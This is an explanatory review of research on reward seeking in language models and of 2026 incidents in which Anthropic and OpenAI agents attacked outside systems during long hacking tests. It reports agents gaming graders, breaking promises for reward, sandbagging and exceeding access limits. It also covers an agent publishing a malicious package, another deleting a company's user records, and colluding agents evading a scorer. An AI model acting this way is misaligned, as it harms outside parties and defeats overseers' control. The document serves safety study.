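If scores can't reveal reward seeking, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues show that when the prompt states the grader's preference, models, including GPT-5.5, can treat the statement as a test and answer as they think the testers want. The team therefore trains the belief into the model's weights, in four steps.

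1. They chose a harmless feature of code that can go one of two ways, such as double or single quotation marks.
2. They described a world in which the grader prefers double quotes while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers single ones. A language model expanded this into about 9,200 articles, memos and other documents.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
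4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

Let R(G double, U single) be the share of programs with double quotes when the grader prefers double and users prefer single. The measure of reward seeking is then

R(G double, U single) − R(G single, U double),

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The researchers mostly report it in log odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable with the rest.

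The method includes a second authority because a model that has learned only that graders like double quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. If the documents give graders and users conflicting preferences, a wish to help users no longer explains why the model follows the grader's. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

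They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so the run had mainly made the model more sensitive to graders. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

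One test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other set the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing tasks.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
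|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version broke its promise in most runs despite having learned that its developers wanted honesty, and kept it in most runs despite having learned that they wanted the task finished. Without any documents, it already broke the promise in close to 87% of runs, so the striking change is how honest it became once it believed that honesty scored well.

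These versions never went through safety training, and the beliefs came from fine-tuning rather than from a context. But a few transcripts, which the researchers chose because they were striking, show models taking their target from the context. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 deliberately disregarded the user. In another, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden file in its workspace checked for it.

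Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the tendency in Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it earn reward.

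Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the model may have had too weak a concept of its grader, but one attempt isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research describes reward seeking as one of a wider family of motivations that would do well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

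### Why varied training may favour a general rule

Arguments about which training pressures make a tendency like this spread have been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

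Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a separate formalism that shows the basic mechanism. A trait is any property that one can score in a prompt and its answer. Let s be that score, let T be its average over everything the model might answer, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of a given answer. If the scoring stays fixed, the change in the trait is

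ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between reinforcement and the trait. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads by natural selection.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts. If a training step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.09 and of all others by 0.99, the covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.009, and the trait's frequency rises to 10.9%. This can happen even if the reward function doesn't refer to the trait, since the trait only has to occur more often in answers that score well. If thinking about the grader doesn't affect the score, the covariance is about zero and selection has little effect on the trait's frequency.

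Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Traits that had no effect on the reward still rose when they occurred with good actions and fell when they occurred with bad ones. They also trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggestion from another person, but they rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely tracked changes in the model's susceptibility to wrong suggestions. In both cases, though, the formula requires the updated model to describe the change from one training step to the next, so it does not forecast the change before training.

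A developer would want the forecast. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the prevalence of safety-relevant behaviours can change dramatically during reinforcement learning, and one can predict the change better by combining how common a behaviour is beforehand with its advantage under the reward. The report compares such predictions with the outcomes of 318 training runs. In its formula, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts and scores Ā above average gains

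Δθ = κη × π × Ā

in log weight per batch, where κη is a constant of the training method.

The variety of the training tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward seeking more likely to emerge, and the formula above gives a simple reason to expect this. Imagine M kinds of task in equal numbers. On each kind, a local habit can earn the reward, and so can the general rule of working out what the grader wants. The rule appears in a share r of all attempts. Each local habit appears in a share h of the attempts at its own kind of task, and therefore in only h/M of all attempts. If both score equally well, the rule gains weight faster when

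r > h/M, or M > h/r.

If the rule appears in one attempt in 1,000 and each habit in one in ten, the rule gains faster once there are more than 100 kinds of task. If the rule starts out ten times rarer, that threshold rises to 1,000 kinds. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar boundary, which is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training, however unlikely it is at first.

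The calculation compares the rule only with local habits. But "do what the developers intend" is also a general rule, so training on varied tasks would favor it over local habits in the same way. Variety may therefore explain why a model learns some general way of handling goals, but which of the two rules it learns depends on the tasks whose graders reward something the developers didn't intend.

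Tasks that reward breaking a rule don't have to be common in training for a model to learn to break it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on jobs that it could complete partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions set a limit on these requests. The model could finish the job within the limit, but exceeding it produced more real work and a higher reward than any permitted strategy. When a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict between limit and reward, the model exceeded the limit for a higher reward in 18.8% of test runs, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on conflict tasks alone. With continued training on the 25% mixture, the rate reached 97.9%, so making the conflict less common delayed the behavior but didn't prevent it.

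Shen also saw violations on tasks where the untrained model had shown none. This is consistent with the covariance formula, in which a trait that never occurs cannot spread, because the untrained model may have committed violations too rarely to be seen. One such group of tasks had 36 clean attempts before training, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

### A limit that nobody chose

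A model can learn things in training that don't lead it to pursue a higher score. Suppose developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a safety researcher later asks it to write a program that tries to evade a monitor, in order to improve the monitor. The task is legitimate but looks dangerous. The model takes on the task but makes only a half-hearted effort without saying so, and it does worse than it would if the same task were described differently.

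This model would have received its goal in the context, but something training left in its weights would have limited how well it pursued that goal, as people who think training sets the limits would expect. But the developers would not have chosen this limit. They wanted the model to refuse dangerous work openly, and instead it made a poor effort on legitimate work. Unless someone noticed the difference in effort, the developers would not have known that training had made the model less likely to succeed at a class of goals.

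Developers could look for such a limit by giving a model the same graded task under both descriptions. If the model tried harder under one, that would also count against the view that it pursues only reward. A model that pursued only reward would try equally hard under both descriptions, provided it recognized that both were graded.

A model might also try to influence what training does to it. In October, Apollo Research described signs of this in the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape future models, and seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model can't have protected a user's new instruction this way, because the instruction didn't exist during training, but it could have protected a general policy for handling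 instructions.

### Making conduct the same across contexts

Developers could try to train a model so that its behavior depends less on the context of a request. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for requests that have the same intent but different wording, such as a harmful request stated plainly and the same request inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. A program can check the answers to some forms of a request, such as multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers usually need a language model as judge, and the model being trained can learn to fool it.

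An obvious approach is to penalize the difference in failure rates between the forms. Suppose the model fails 10% of the multiple-choice versions and 50% of the free-form ones. Training could then remove the penalty by making the model fail 50% of both. The researchers' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization, holds the checkable form fixed as an anchor and penalizes only the others:

Σ (R_c − R_anchor)²,

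where R_c is the failure rate (more generally, the negative of the expected reward) in form c, and the penalty's gradient cannot change R_anchor. If free-form answers score suspiciously better than the anchor, the penalty pushes against them too, because the judge may have been fooled.

In tests of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the method raised accuracy across groups of matched prompts by 12.71% on the kinds of prompt used in training, and raised consistency by 33.49% on other kinds. The gains therefore extended to unfamiliar wording. They don't show that the model would behave the same way over a long run or under a new goal, where a developer may have no checkable version of the request to use as an anchor.

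Training can also target good traits directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B. The training improved the model's behaviour in subject areas it had not covered and made the model better at resisting prompts that assigned it a hostile persona. Other models improved much less. The researchers suspect that the training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

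The economic model in *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) suggests why transfer might vary so much. A principal prescribes an agent's actions in some situations, hoping to change the agent's bias everywhere. If only certain patterns of bias are possible, training in a few situations can correct the bias in the others, and the principal should overcorrect in the trained ones because the agent's bias moves only part of the way. If any pattern is possible, the agent can obey in the trained situations and keep its old bias elsewhere, so the benefit of generalization disappears. Reward seeking raises this problem because a model that seeks reward can behave one way when a grader seems to be present and another way when none does.

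### Training where breaking the limit pays

Shen tested a remedy on the same tasks that had taught the model to exceed its limits. The environment recorded every violation, and the new training subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any run that contained one. If the best permitted strategy earns V_c and the best violation earns V_s, staying within the limits pays best when

λ > V_s − V_c.

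With rewards of 0.7 and 1.0, for example, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen used a penalty of 1. The instructions stayed the same, and the model received no demonstrations of good behaviour.

| Result on the outside-service task | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Jobs completed without a violation, strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
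| Work done when the limit was raised (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

In the last row, where the instructions allowed more requests, the model used them and did nearly as much work as the model trained on reward alone. This shows that it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

The penalty also reduced violations on tasks unlike those in training. In 32 new tasks, the rules about what evidence the agent needed before publishing its work changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward, and both did all of the real work. In another workflow, where an approval brought new obligations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. In a third, where both evidence rules and permissions changed, the improvement was only 10.9 percentage points. Adding the penalty after a model had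 already learned to violate limits only partly corrected its behavior.

This result supports the view that developers can train for goals they have not listed, since the new rules arrived during the run and the model had never practised them. But the evidence has weaknesses. Task-only training had made violations much more common in the original tasks, so part of the advantage on the new tasks may come from avoiding that damage. The model was also small, and its instructions always stated the limits, whereas users often leave theirs unstated.

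A reward seeker could also have produced the same results by learning that graders in this kind of environment check for violations. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. If so, the training would carry over less well to settings without a grader. Their method could test this on two copies of Shen's model. One would learn from documents that graders ignore violations while users care about them, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies violated limits equally often, the original training probably taught the model more than a belief about graders.

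The penalty also needs a check that catches violations. If the check catches a share d of them, the expected penalty is dλ, so with λ = 1 and a gain of 0.3 from cheating, catching just over 30% would be enough to outweigh the gain on average. But the check catches some kinds of violation more often than others, and training then favours the kinds it misses. To avoid this, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of weights instead of penalizing the cheating, and removed those weights after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

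## Did tests before release predict behaviour in long runs?

Most of the experiments so far used small models, short runs or situations that researchers had arranged. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during runs lasting many hours, in some cases days. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those systems, and detailed accounts of both have since come out.

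Both sets of break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. The companies had switched off the filters that normally stop their models from helping with cyberattacks and instructed the agents to attack practice targets. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use, but better evidence of whether developers knew what their models would do once something unexpected happened in a long run.

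### Four incidents at Anthropic

In each of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag, from a practice machine. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which an outside firm had built, left the internet open. The prompts did not list which systems were within bounds. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

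Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In July, it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In August, it found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and no other case was as serious.

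| Model | What happened before it turned to outside systems | What it took those systems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet within about 30 actions | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Its practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, with other contestants' practice targets |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked its practice target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag | A real company that was part of the exercise |
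| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own practice machine by accident and tried to quit, but the command didn't work | Machines belonging to the exercise |

Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. All of them apparently belonged to security firms that scan new packages. Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records and deleted some of them.

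In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling its surroundings a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that reading and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). But the models never stopped working on the exercise they were given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond it.

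### Replaying a run with one thing changed

To find out what caused the behaviour, Anthropic used a method called resampling. Researchers cut off a transcript after an action, changed part of the history, and had the same model continue from that point many times. Another model then graded each continuation, for instance on whether the attack went ahead. In the earlier notation, they compared π(hₜ; θ) with π(h′ₜ; θ), where h′ₜ is the edited history. The weights θ are the same in both, so any reliable difference must come from the edit.

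When a resampled continuation lasted several steps, a model had to invent the outside systems' responses. The history also contained everything the tested model had done before the cut, including any harm, so resampling measures how a model would carry on from a given point, not how likely it was to get there.

The results for Opus 4.7 are the easiest to interpret. Anthropic replayed the period in which the model attacked the real company, and added different pieces of information.

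| Information added | Continuations that still acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had acted on the assumption that it was authorized, and it mostly stopped once the history contradicted that assumption.

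Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its practice environment in about 45% of continuations, the same as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the route it had planned. Even then, in 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

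The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognized a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

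The researchers got much better results when they added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The research model then quit every time, within four turns of discovering that its practice machine was gone.

### How the run affected the model's judgement

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its run, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not consider the matter in 27%.

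This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the run. The fresh copies were asked directly, whereas the model in the run had to raise the matter itself. The copies also weren't given the prompt, which contained the false statement that there was no internet access, and a model that relies on its prompt will interpret ambiguous outputs in light of that statement.

Another test avoids both problems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70 of 1,881, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt was the same throughout, and the evidence that the systems were real grew over the run. Near the end, after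 software had replaced the older part of the history with a summary for the second time, the figure rose to about 40%.

By the same arithmetic as for examples of unwanted behaviour, a few dozen independent outputs should have overcome even a very strong initial belief in a simulation, and Mythos 5 saw many hundreds. But the outputs were not independent, because one assumption could explain them all. Every output would be as likely in a perfect copy of the internet as in reality, so no output could distinguish the two. The research model adopted almost exactly this theory. Its mistake lay more in accepting such an extravagant theory, which happened to let it continue, than in how it handled any single output.

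Instructions also had less effect when more of the model's own turns followed them. At points where Mythos 5 was about to do something harmful, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. This resembles the copying of earlier output that Kwon, Koh and colleagues found in coding problems, and it is a serious weakness in runs of 2,000 actions.

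The effect of length itself is less clear. Mythos 5 settled on its plan in the first 4% of its run, while Opus 4.7 kept to its practice target for almost 90% of its run. As with the refund agent, neither run shows behaviour gradually getting worse. In three of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems after its permitted routes had failed or disappeared, and a long run gives this more time to happen. The research model's practice machine shut down only because the run had passed 24 hours, so a shorter test would not have included the shutdown.

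### OpenAI's agents and their message board

The agents in the OpenAI case were not alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened.

From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, although the designers hadn't intended this. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared store of software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research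 model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them had concluded were impossible. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. They did not simply submit these answers because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject anything obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not included that check, so the scorer would have accepted the answers, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it.

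The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

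- One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.
- Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials.
- A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the one that had asked complied.

In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

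More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. That rate can't be generalized to other agents, because most of those that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task, and the great majority of OpenAI's agents never used it. OpenAI's report, quoted by Reece (2026), also emphasizes that the agents rarely gave up and that some tried increasingly risky strategies as they used more reasoning effort.

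There had been warnings. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the software store, which they also used to leave one another messages. After their activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI paused several evaluations, dealt with the flaw that had given them this access, and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the tests restarting. They could not have learned this from the old messages. Clearing the shared context had left in place both the agents' tendencies and the conditions that brought them out, including the impossible tasks.

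### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration up to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI had also withdrawn the internal model behind most of the attack, even from its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't run it to do the kind of resampling that was so informative at Anthropic.

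The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

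OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to Wijk and colleagues, it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings.

Anthropic's assessment is the company's own account of its models. In September, METR agreed to investigate the same incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). That month METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's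 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the incidents.

### New goals, or the same goal without the limits?

At one point Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency as a step towards its original goal, though in isolation this could look like a new one. It was trying to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, which it needed to publish the package that was supposed to obtain the flag. The research model quit as soon as its instructions allowed it to, which also counts against a new goal, because an agent that had come to value breaking into systems for its own sake would have continued.

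What failed was a limit. Training had apparently given these models some reluctance to attack real outsiders, because a plain statement that the target was real or off limits usually stopped them. Let F be the judgement that an action is forbidden and h the history so far. Then

P(attack | h) = P(F | h) × P(attack | F, h) + P(not F | h) × P(attack | not F, h).

Even if training makes P(attack | F, h) very small, an agent can still be dangerous if P(F | h) falls during the run. P(F | h) seems to have fallen a long way for Mythos 5, since the model became less and less willing to acknowledge that its actions might affect anyone.

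A less charitable reading is that Mythos 5 partly knew and carried on regardless. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described it as simulated in its reasoning. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats their output as weak evidence. If this reading is right, the limit itself was weaker than the equation suggests, though the goal would still be the one in the prompt.

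Anthropic's prompts had left the limits unstated, but OpenAI's agents were explicitly instructed to use only the specified weakness, and they disobeyed. Part of the reason may be that the instructions tied this limit to the score, by warning that other methods would fail. The agents largely treated the rule as a feature of the scorer that they could satisfy or fake, as one would expect from reward seeking. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models ever did.

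The OpenAI agents' loyalty to one another is the best candidate for a goal that arose in context. Their task included no instruction to cooperate, but some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. One agent set up a device to report on the scorer after the agent had finished, and noted that it would gain nothing from this. Another, with a very large budget left, hesitated to give up its run until its peers persuaded it.

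However, many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so the sacrifice was small. The agent that invented the reporting device removed its own copy minutes before submitting, because the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to others. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had rewarded the agents for collaborating in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The loyalty could therefore be a trained habit that the board triggered. Researchers could test this by giving copies of the model the same messages, with and without requests for help, after their own tasks were safely complete. If an agent helped without being asked, it would be harder to explain its behaviour as following instructions.

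### What the tests had missed

Earlier audits had found milder forms of both faults that Anthropic identified. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. But Anthropic admits that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds.

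Random testing would have been unlikely to expose the problem. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 runs, and the first three incidents accounted for six of them, or about one in 23,500. A model that failed that rarely would have an 88% chance of passing all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests. When Anthropic later built tests around the situation in these incidents, failures were common.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Attempt to escape a test environment during other coding work |
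|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column of results shows that models were also willing to cross boundaries outside hacking exercises, on other tasks they could not finish within their limits. The two newest models did much better than the rest on these tasks. In the hacking exercise, they improved greatly on Mythos 5 but did no better than the older models. Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in only 22% of these runs, yet it had attacked a real company four times, so a modest rate on this test is not very reassuring. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the exact figures, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

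A deeper problem is that these simulated tests cannot directly measure how often a model mistakes a real system for a fake one. The models caused severe harm only when they thought, correctly, that their surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Outside the tests, what matters is how often they would believe this wrongly.

The clearest missed warning came when Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained the first with early versions of what it calls alignment environments. In some of these, an obstacle makes an ordinary task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained the second version without these environments and also penalised it for unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between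 training runs. Employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers removing those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It then scored biased reasoning across 60 simulated runs on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version trained with the broader set. Better training could apparently have reduced the biased reasoning, but the tests Anthropic ran at the time were too insensitive to show that removing the environments mattered. Because the scores come from simulations, they don't show how much the same training would have changed the model's behaviour in the real incidents.

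Monitoring has a related weakness, because a monitor that trusts a model's stated reasoning can accept the same false excuse as the model.

Anthropic is adding runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents to its evaluations. It has also asked outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. Evaluators could also place real machines of their own on the open internet, outside the stated bounds of an exercise. If a model dismissed those machines as simulated, it would be making the same mistake as Mythos 5, but only the evaluators would be affected.
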